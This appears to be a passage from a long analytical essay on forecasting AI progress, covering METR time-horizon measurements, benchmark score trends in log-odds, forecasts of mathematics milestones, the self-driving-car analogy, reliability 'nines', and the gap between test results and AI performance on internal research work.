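METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than 12 times the bottom, but that is only about 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. The measurement is precise enough to place the model on the trend to within roughly a year, but not to show whether it is better than a rival released the same month.

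The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it was running out of them. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The longer tasks in the November update should help, although longer tasks are harder to time.

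Errors in the human timings affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of timing errors on METR's data. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would move the work-year date by four months at the recent pace.

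An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have used more skilled people for its harder tasks. Skilled people finish sooner, so the longest tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not check this and has asked METR for the data.

Nguyen and Fithian allowed each doubling in the time a task takes humans to add a different amount of difficulty for AI, instead of assuming that every doubling adds the same amount. They found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

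The leading models passed through that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so it may explain some of the rapid growth in those years. It cannot explain the growth since, which was all above that stretch. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Over the next 21 months, the longest horizon grew to about 40 hours, doubling roughly every four months.

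### A scale without equal units

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even if METR could remove all these errors, the time horizon would not show how much more capable AI had become. Lewis objects to talk of "doubling" on a scale without a true zero. Even comparing the sizes of two improvements requires a scale with equal units, and nobody has one for AI capability.

Treating capability as proportional to the time horizon leads to odd conclusions. After METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, its estimated horizons were 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. By that measure, AI progressed more in the two and a half months between the two models than in its entire previous history.

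Lewis suggests that the horizon may grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. An adult can recall a multiplication in a second, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral mathematics exam. If AI improved by equal steps in difficulty, its horizon would therefore grow exponentially. In METR's data, each additional six percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The same results therefore rise in nearly straight lines when plotted as the share of tasks solved, but curve steeply upwards when plotted as the horizon.

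The ECI has the same problem. Its units depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose to convert scores into capability, and other curves fit the data about as well. Researchers also design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the benchmarks behind the index change as the models do.

Lewis thinks this could explain why both measures appeared to speed up in 2024. AI companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering, and researchers began releasing many more benchmarks that test reasoning. The newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times more sharply on average, so the same improvement may produce a bigger change in score. METR's tasks similarly combine two kinds of work, very short actions and longer tasks, and the leading models progressed from the first kind to the second at about the same time. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.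 If the explanation is right, the agreement between the ECI and METR is weak evidence that AI progress really sped up, because both measures may have the same flaw.

This objection weakens claims about the pace of AI more than it weakens short-range forecasts. A forecaster can predict METR's next measurement even if equal steps on its scale don't represent equal gains in capability, as long as the trend line stays straight. Even if the 2024 bend came entirely from a change of tasks, the steeper slope would still be the right one to extend for tasks of the newer kind. The forecast would be at risk when the tasks next changed, and METR has just added another set.

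Rankings are also valid, because a model that scores higher across many tests is probably better at what they test. Comparisons of dates are valid too. If one company reaches a certain score five months after another, it is five months behind on that measure, whatever the score means. Statements such as "AI is twice as capable as last year" or "AI is halfway to AGI" are not valid, because they assume that each point on the scale represents the same amount of capability. The second also assumes a known score for AGI.

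Mid-2028 is therefore a reasonable forecast for when METR will measure a time horizon of one work year, with perhaps a year or two of error either way. Using that date to forecast AGI also requires an argument that task length tracks AGI. Naam (2026) gives a reason for doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculating that horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work.

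## Predicting a single milestone

The date of a single achievement is hard to predict even when the trends behind it hold. Extending METR's trend at the end of 2025 gave a good estimate of how long a task AI could handle a year later, but no indication that AI would solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in September 2026. Individual skills improve much less evenly than the average of many skills. Test scores also tend to stay near zero and then rise quickly, so a small error in timing becomes a large error in the predicted score.

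### Smooth error, uneven skills

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Its average error at this, known as the loss, falls very smoothly as developers spend more computing power on training. If C is the computing power, the loss is roughly

L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

The constant c is the error that no amount of computing power removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate all three constants from smaller models. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the removable part of the error by about 11%.

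*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) pointed out that particular skills don't follow this curve. One example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, which OpenAI built in several sizes. Versions with up to about 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got fewer than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion version got about 8% right, and the 175-billion version about 80%. Such a jump barely changes the loss, because the loss is an average over all words and very few words are the answers to sums.

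OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, according to its 2023 technical report. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But extending past trends would have failed on a test of whether a model judges a gamble by its odds or by its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, so the trend implied that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it got nearly everything right.

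Current models are still uneven across subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A forecaster who knew only the overall score would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score and overestimated its software engineering score.

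### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps in performance come from all-or-nothing scoring.

Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. Each time the model's error rate per digit halves, its score changes as follows:

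| Chance of getting a digit wrong | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 8% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 5% | 77% |

The scores in the first column improve steadily, while those in the second seem to rise suddenly from near zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which was exact matching.

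Their argument explains the jumps, but the jumps still matter because people want the whole sum right, and most milestones are all-or-nothing by definition. Forecasters who can see more than the published exact-match score can use the argument to get early warning, since a falling error per digit lets them predict the jump while the exact-match score is still close to zero. Choosing the right gradual measure is much harder for a mathematical proof or a piece of legal advice than for a sum.

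### Predicting benchmark scores from computing power

Researchers have since tried to predict benchmark scores in general, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on whether the loss of small models predicts how well larger ones will do on particular tasks. A linear relationship fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

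Other researchers predict scores with different methods. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from the computing power used in training, without predicting the loss first. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes, much as the ECI does, that a few underlying abilities affect many scores, and allows for differences between model families. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to predict each task's future scores from its past ones. The network's predictions on 66 tasks were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula.

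An error of two points is impressive, but these methods only work for tests that already exist, and they usually need a record of past scores. They work best for a developer who knows how it will train its next model. Outsiders forecasting next year's scores don't know how much computing power companies will use or what new training methods they will find.

### Why scores shoot up in the middle

Even with perfectly steady progress, a test score does not rise in a straight line. It can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it usually follows an S-curve, slow at both ends and fast in the middle. Forecasters can straighten the curve by converting the score p into log-odds:

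ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% is 0 in log-odds, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. Under the ECI's model, the log-odds are proportional to the gap between the AI's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so if capability rises steadily, the log-odds do too.

Scores on FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, have risen unusually fast. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 original problems, each typically the product of weeks of research. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI released the section in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!"). In log-odds, the score rose from −2.9 to 3.7, or 6.6 units in 14 months, about 5.7 units a year. At this pace, a score climbs from 10% to 90% (4.4 units) in about nine months.

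| Time | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before reaching 50% | −5.7 | 0.3% |
| 6 months before | −2.9 | 5% |
| 3 months before | −1.4 | 19% |
| On the date | 0 | 50% |
| 3 months after | 1.4 | 81% |
| 6 months after | 2.9 | 95% |

A forecaster who predicts that AI will reach 50% three months too early or too late will predict 81% or 19% for the date it actually does, an error of 31 points. The same timing error produces a much smaller error in percentage points where the curve is flat.

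This is roughly what happened to Benjamin Todd's forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recounts that the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The score reached 32% at least a year early, when it was already rising steeply. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those rises are 0.7 and 0.8 units, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

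Forecasting in log-odds would have been more accurate for Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives a score of 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, four months after Tier 4's launch. Adding a constant number of percentage points each month gives a forecast of about 52% for September 2026, while adding a constant number of log-odds units gives 89%. The actual score was 97.6%.

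This calculation depends on a handful of problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that the best model at the launch, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3%, or three problems out of 48. Starting from three problems gives a forecast of 82%, and starting from two gives 93%. Which problems a model solves also varies from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each, and eight different problems between them.

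The problems also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If models could get no credit for those 19, the original set's maximum score was about 62%, and the early scores understated what AI could do. Measuring the log-odds against that ceiling raises the November forecast to 95%, but nobody knew in November how many problems were faulty.

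### One pace does not fit every test

The log-odds method requires a rate of improvement, which varies widely between tests. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting AGI soon, forecast test scores for the end of 2025. The starting scores below include results from OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Change in log-odds |
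|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 2.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.1 |

Some forecasters expected rapid gains on SWE-bench because they thought it was on the steep part of its S-curve. They were right about the curve's shape but overestimated the pace, as scores rose by only 0.5 units, about a quarter as much as on OSWorld or Cybench. The pace also changed within a single benchmark, FrontierMath, where scores rose by 0.8 units in 2025 and about three in the first nine months of 2026, though part of that increase came from the correction of faulty problems.

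How quickly scores on a test rise depends largely on how much its problems vary in difficulty. If all the problems are about equally hard for AI, models go from solving almost none to almost all within a short time. If they range from easy to nearly impossible, the score rises slowly over many years. Forecasters can estimate the range of difficulty from early results, but a new test doesn't have any yet.

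### ARC-AGI and scores of zero

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. Shortly after its release in March 2025, a sceptic in an online debate listed scores of 0.0% for seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, and argued that a chart of them would be mostly a flat line. The newest reasoning models had already reached a few percent, and by spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 85%. Going from 4% to 85% is a gain of 4.9 log-odds units in about a year, nearly as fast as progress on FrontierMath Tier 4.

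The sceptic was right that models in early 2025 could not solve puzzles that most people could, but their scores of zero were weak evidence about how long that would last. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving each puzzle and one with a 0.5% chance will both usually score zero on a test of 100 puzzles, although the second is 1.6 units further along. Models would also score zero on a test that AI will never pass. A forecaster needs other evidence, such as partial credit or scores on an easier version, to distinguish such a test from one that models are getting closer to passing.

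In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of the games, while leading AI models scored under 1%. By October GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the higher score.

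Even on the standard setup, the rise was at least five log-odds units in about seven months. The two setups differed by more than six units, so a forecast for this test could have been badly wrong only because it did not specify the setup.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. About three years earlier, several people had published probabilities that AI would reach a gold-medal score.

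| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 2.3% |
| Subject experts in the same tournament | 8.6% |
| Paul Christiano | under 8% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 16% |

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. Christiano and Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, wanted a prediction that would help settle their disagreement about how suddenly AI would improve. The result favours forecasters who gave it a higher chance, though it can't prove a probability of 2.3% wrong, since events that unlikely do sometimes happen. It favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by a factor of at least two, and over the superforecasters by a factor of about seven.

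Much better evidence that AI could soon reach gold came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of the gold cutoff. They did take up to three days on some problems. Still, anyone who gave AI only a few percent chance of gold in 2025 after that had overlooked this result.

Both systems scored exactly 35 points in 2025, which was the cutoff for gold, so they would have missed it if they had lost a single point. Christiano had also given a chance of under 4% that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads. That was usually the sixth problem, and neither system solved it in 2025. The same performance therefore produced only one of the two events he had thought unlikely. It would have been better to forecast the number of points than the medal.

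### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed about how much credit belonged to people and how much to machines.

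A second followed within 11 weeks. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) discusses the 20 November announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Few forecasters had expected this so soon. Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives 277 experts' forecasts from August and September 2025. The table also includes a Manifold market, *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, and a Metaculus question (2024) with only 17 forecasters.

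| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves such a problem | Median about 2054 |
| Manifold traders, April 2025 | AI solves one | 24% by the end of 2027 |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves one | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI solves one independently, and a journal publishes the proof | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 |

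These forecasters were predicting somewhat different events. Metaculus requires that AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result, which could take years. Some of LEAP's forecasters gave low numbers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Those numbers may still be right for the date of the first prize for AI's work, though they would have been wrong as forecasts of when AI would do the mathematics.

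### What could have predicted it

Many of LEAP's more sceptical forecasters started from the historical record. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which gives about a 9% chance of another between the survey and the end of 2027, close to the median expert's 10%. But the rate comes from a period when only people were working on the problems, so it was a poor guide to what AI would do.

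Benchmarks gave a better clue. LEAP found that forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited progress on FrontierMath and at the Olympiad, while the more sceptical ones said that Millennium problems need new ideas. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That was reasonable in 2025, when nobody had measured the gap. Test designers underestimated AI too. According to henry, Epoch AI once suggested on its website that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

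The most specific clue was a 2025 statement, which LEAP's forecasters attributed to the head of Google DeepMind, that the company and a team of mathematicians were within "a year or year and a half" of solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes. The statement was right about the problem and only slightly early, although a different company announced the solution. But in June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Forecasters had to choose between a company with an interest in sounding optimistic and an expert with no such interest, and in this case the company was closer to the truth.

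The evidence became much stronger in the summer of 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists several earlier results. In May, OpenAI announced that AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. In July, a mathematician using Claude Fable 5 presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. On 1 August, OpenAI published new results on ten more problems. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that in June the best model also solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof. By August, a forecaster who still relied on the old rate of one solution in 25 years was ignoring much of the recent evidence.

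Even then, an ordinary test could have been misleading. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the others solved none. The effort on Navier–Stokes was much larger. *Live Science* reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours.

The number of attempts matters because a first solution needs only one success. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, 10,000 of them have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. A model with that success rate would almost certainly score zero on a normal benchmark. Real agents share ideas, so their attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how a famous problem can be solved while the average score on similar problems is still very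 low. It helps that a computer can check formal proofs and reliably find the one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones, but few office tasks have such a check.

The odds are also higher when a solution to any one of several problems would count. If AI had had an independent 5% chance of solving each of the six remaining Millennium problems by the end of 2027, the chance of it solving at least one would have been 26%. Together with the benchmark trends, this suggests that 25% would have been a more sensible forecast than 7% in autumn 2025, though it would still have meant that the event probably wouldn't happen. By August 2026 a forecaster could have justified a much higher number, but that was only weeks before the event.

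The Erdős problems offer a chance to make such a forecast in advance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or −3.5 in log-odds. At Tier 4's pace of 5.7 log-odds units a year, AI would solve half of the problems by about spring 2027. At two units a year, the pace of OSWorld and Cybench in 2025, it would take until about mid-2028, and at SWE-bench's pace until 2033. The slower dates deserve weight because open problems probably vary more in difficulty than solved ones. Forecasting which of the 68 will be solved next is even harder, because nobody knows how difficult a problem is until someone solves it.

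## Estimating how much of the way is left

A trend shows how fast AI is progressing, but the date of AGI also depends on how far AI still has to go. Some people argue that AGI is closer than it looks, because most of the visible results of exponential growth come in the last few doublings. Others argue that it is further off, because the remaining work is harder than what AI has already mastered. Both arguments are partly right. AI does much worse at real research work than its results on METR's tasks suggest. If its ability at real work is growing as fast as its test results, the gap is roughly 18 months to two years of progress. If that ability is growing more slowly, AGI could be many years further off than the test results suggest.

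### Why the end can be closer than it looks

Counted in doublings, AI has come 62% of the way from GPT-4's four minutes to a work year. METR's November 2026 measurement of about 40 hours is 9.2 doublings above GPT-4 and 5.6 short of a work year, even though 40 hours is only 2% of a work year. The Human Genome Project was in a similar position when it had read 1% of the genome.

As Lewis argues, nobody has a scale of capability with equal units, so neither 2% nor 62% measures how much capability is missing. It is safer to express the remaining distance as the number of months needed to reach a stated target at a stated pace.

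Progress can also stay hidden for economic reasons. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that one person has to do together, and AI can do nine of them. The employer still needs the person. Someone who judges AI by the number of jobs it has taken over will see no change until AI learns the tenth task, when the change will be sudden. So AI's small effect on employment so far is weak evidence that AGI is far away. But the tenth task may be the hardest, and this reasoning doesn't show how long AI will take to learn it.

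### What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the usual example of a last stretch that took longer than expected. In October 2010 Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional human control. Forecasts over the next decade went as follows.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times*, October 2010: even the most optimistic predictions are for more than eight years | After late 2018 | Waymo, formerly Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
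| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo was carrying selected Phoenix residents, usually with an employee at the wheel |
| Ford, August 2016: a ride service using cars without steering wheels | 2021 | Ford never launched it, and stopped funding its self-driving partner in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not do it |
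| General Motors, November 2017: driverless taxis in large cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

The oldest forecast for self-driving cars was the most accurate. Later forecasters had seen much better demonstrations, and several expected the remaining work to take only a year or two. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's work on self-driving software, has described a faultless ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The public had to wait another six years for a driverless ride, and then could take one in only one area.

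A robotaxi with an employee at the wheel saves no wages, so years of improving reliability produced almost no business. Growth was fast once the cars no longer needed drivers. Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and over 400,000 in February 2026, by then in six US metropolitan areas, which means ridership doubled about every seven months.

Self-driving cars therefore support both arguments. Getting from a good demonstration to a car with no one in the driver's seat took far longer than most companies expected, and most of the visible results came after that point.

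Some forecasters allowed more time. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) mentions a bet on autonomous vehicles that he made with Ryan Avent in 2010 and won when it came due in March 2026. Even after 16 years, the winner of such a bet depends on its wording. A bet that driverless taxis would operate in several large cities would have won, but not a bet that most cars would drive themselves.

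### What each extra nine costs

Karpathy attributes the delay to the work needed for reliability, saying that every "nine" takes about the same amount. In an October 2025 interview, he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. A success rate of 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He said his team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines in five years.

Each additional nine of reliability removes 90% of the remaining failures, so the gains look smaller in percentage points even if each nine takes the same amount of work. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine points, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9. The remaining failures also become harder to find. If a self-driving car makes a serious mistake every 100 miles, its engineers will see ten mistakes in 1,000 miles, but after one more nine they will see only one over the same distance.

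American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 80 million miles. A self-driving car that makes a potentially fatal mistake every 8,000 miles would need four more nines of reliability to match them, which would take eight years at two years per nine.

The philosopher Toby Ord published a simple model in 2025 that connects nines to time horizons. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

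P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Setting it to 0.99 gives t = 0.0145h, about a seventieth.

METR's measured gaps are wider than the gap in Ord's model, where the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. For OpenAI's earlier model o3, the figures were 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. The last column below extends GPT-5's two measured horizons with METR's type of curve.

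| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon if failure is equally likely at every moment | GPT-5's horizon on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | half a minute |

The gap is probably wider because some kinds of task are much harder for AI than others of the same length, as GPT-5's uneven results on two-hour tasks showed. Under Ord's model, GPT-5 would succeed at each of those tasks about half the time.

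The difference matters because random failures are easier to fix. If a system succeeds 80% of the time at random, three attempts will produce at least one success 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³), and a reliable checker can then reject the bad work. But if the system always fails at the same fifth of the tasks, retrying those tasks won't help.

If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, requiring higher reliability only postpones the date. In Ord's model, going from 90% to 99% reliability on tasks of a given length requires the 50% horizon to grow about tenfold, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. Each step takes about 12 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or two years if they double every seven, which is close to Karpathy's experience at Tesla. At the faster pace, going from 50% to 99% takes about 22 months in Ord's model and 29 months on GPT-5's curve. Requiring 99% reliability would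 move the forecast of a one-year horizon from mid-2028 to 2030.

Most desk work can be less reliable than driving, because people can check a report before anyone acts on it. Karpathy thinks software needs almost as much reliability as driving, since a single mistake can expose the private data of millions of people. AGI has to do both kinds of work, so the jobs that need the most reliability could delay it for years after AI can do a typical job.

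### Work that is hard to score

Requiring higher reliability would add a predictable delay if AI were improving equally fast at everything. But METR measures its time horizon on tasks that a computer can score, unlike much of what people do at work. Timothy Lee notes that real tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, or whether the finished work is good.

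To study part of this difference, METR scored its original tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a single mistake can ruin the work and whether the situation changes by itself. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that no model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been METR's headline result. But METR also found that success on messier tasks was improving at a similar pace to success on the less messy ones, which suggests a delay rather than a slower trend.

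Epoch AI later found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in these fields, which makes it easy to train AI by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. If so, a doubling time of seven months could still be a better estimate for that work than 3.6 months.

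In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested AI models on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Designing a good test requires deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating how the result could mislead. AI would need this kind of skill to run a research programme by itself, so its failure to design good tests counts against the idea that long coding tasks make up nearly all of that work.

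A count of useful designs hides progress that a finer scale reveals, as the early scores of zero on ARC-AGI did. METR now rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But two ratings a year apart are not enough to estimate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

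### AI at work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how well AI does the jobs their staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

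An agent that can do such tasks may still not do them reliably. Fortune (2026) reported from the same announcement that over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published more detailed results on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). When staff delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents finished 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If a model's odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, one with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks should succeed at about 93% of three-hour tasks.

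Results also varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report, similarly concludes that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research, but that people remain involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly.

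The technology writer Ramez Naam used the two companies' data to estimate the 80% time horizons, on internal work, of the models their staff were using. Naam then compared these with the 80% horizons expected on METR's tasks, based on the models' ECI scores. The expected METR horizons were 33 times as long as the internal ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

Naam also compared the internal horizons with that of the best model on the trend at the start of September 2026. That model's estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

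Agents at OpenAI have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 46% success rate on tasks of around three hours, which implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. That is about ten times the 80% horizon, a wider gap than in METR's results for GPT-5. The agents fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones, so task length predicts difficulty less well inside OpenAI than in METR's tests.

### How much does the gap matter?

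A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, internal horizons would reach the present test-based level in about 18 months. The 133-fold gap is about seven doublings, which would take about 25 months.

This assumes that horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on tests, but Naam argues that they grow more slowly. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. If horizons double every 3.6 months on tests and every seven months on real work, a 33-fold gap between them will grow to about 100-fold within a year.

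The table starts from 12 minutes in October 2026 and shows how much depends on the pace.

| Doubling time on real work | 80% horizon in October 2027 | Reaches a work week | Reaches a work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 hours | early 2029 | late 2030 |
| 7 months | 39 minutes | spring 2031 | mid-2034 |
| 12 months | 24 minutes | mid-2034 | early 2040 |

Four months of data aren't enough to tell which row is right. At the fastest pace, the internal horizon would have only slightly more than doubled in that time, and a change in what people ask AI to do could hide a doubling. OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If researchers give agents harder three-hour tasks as the agents improve, the success rate on three-hour tasks will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

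The gap may be partly an artefact. *MIT Technology Review* found that people disagree about how to interpret it, and Naam's essay has an addendum on three objections: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

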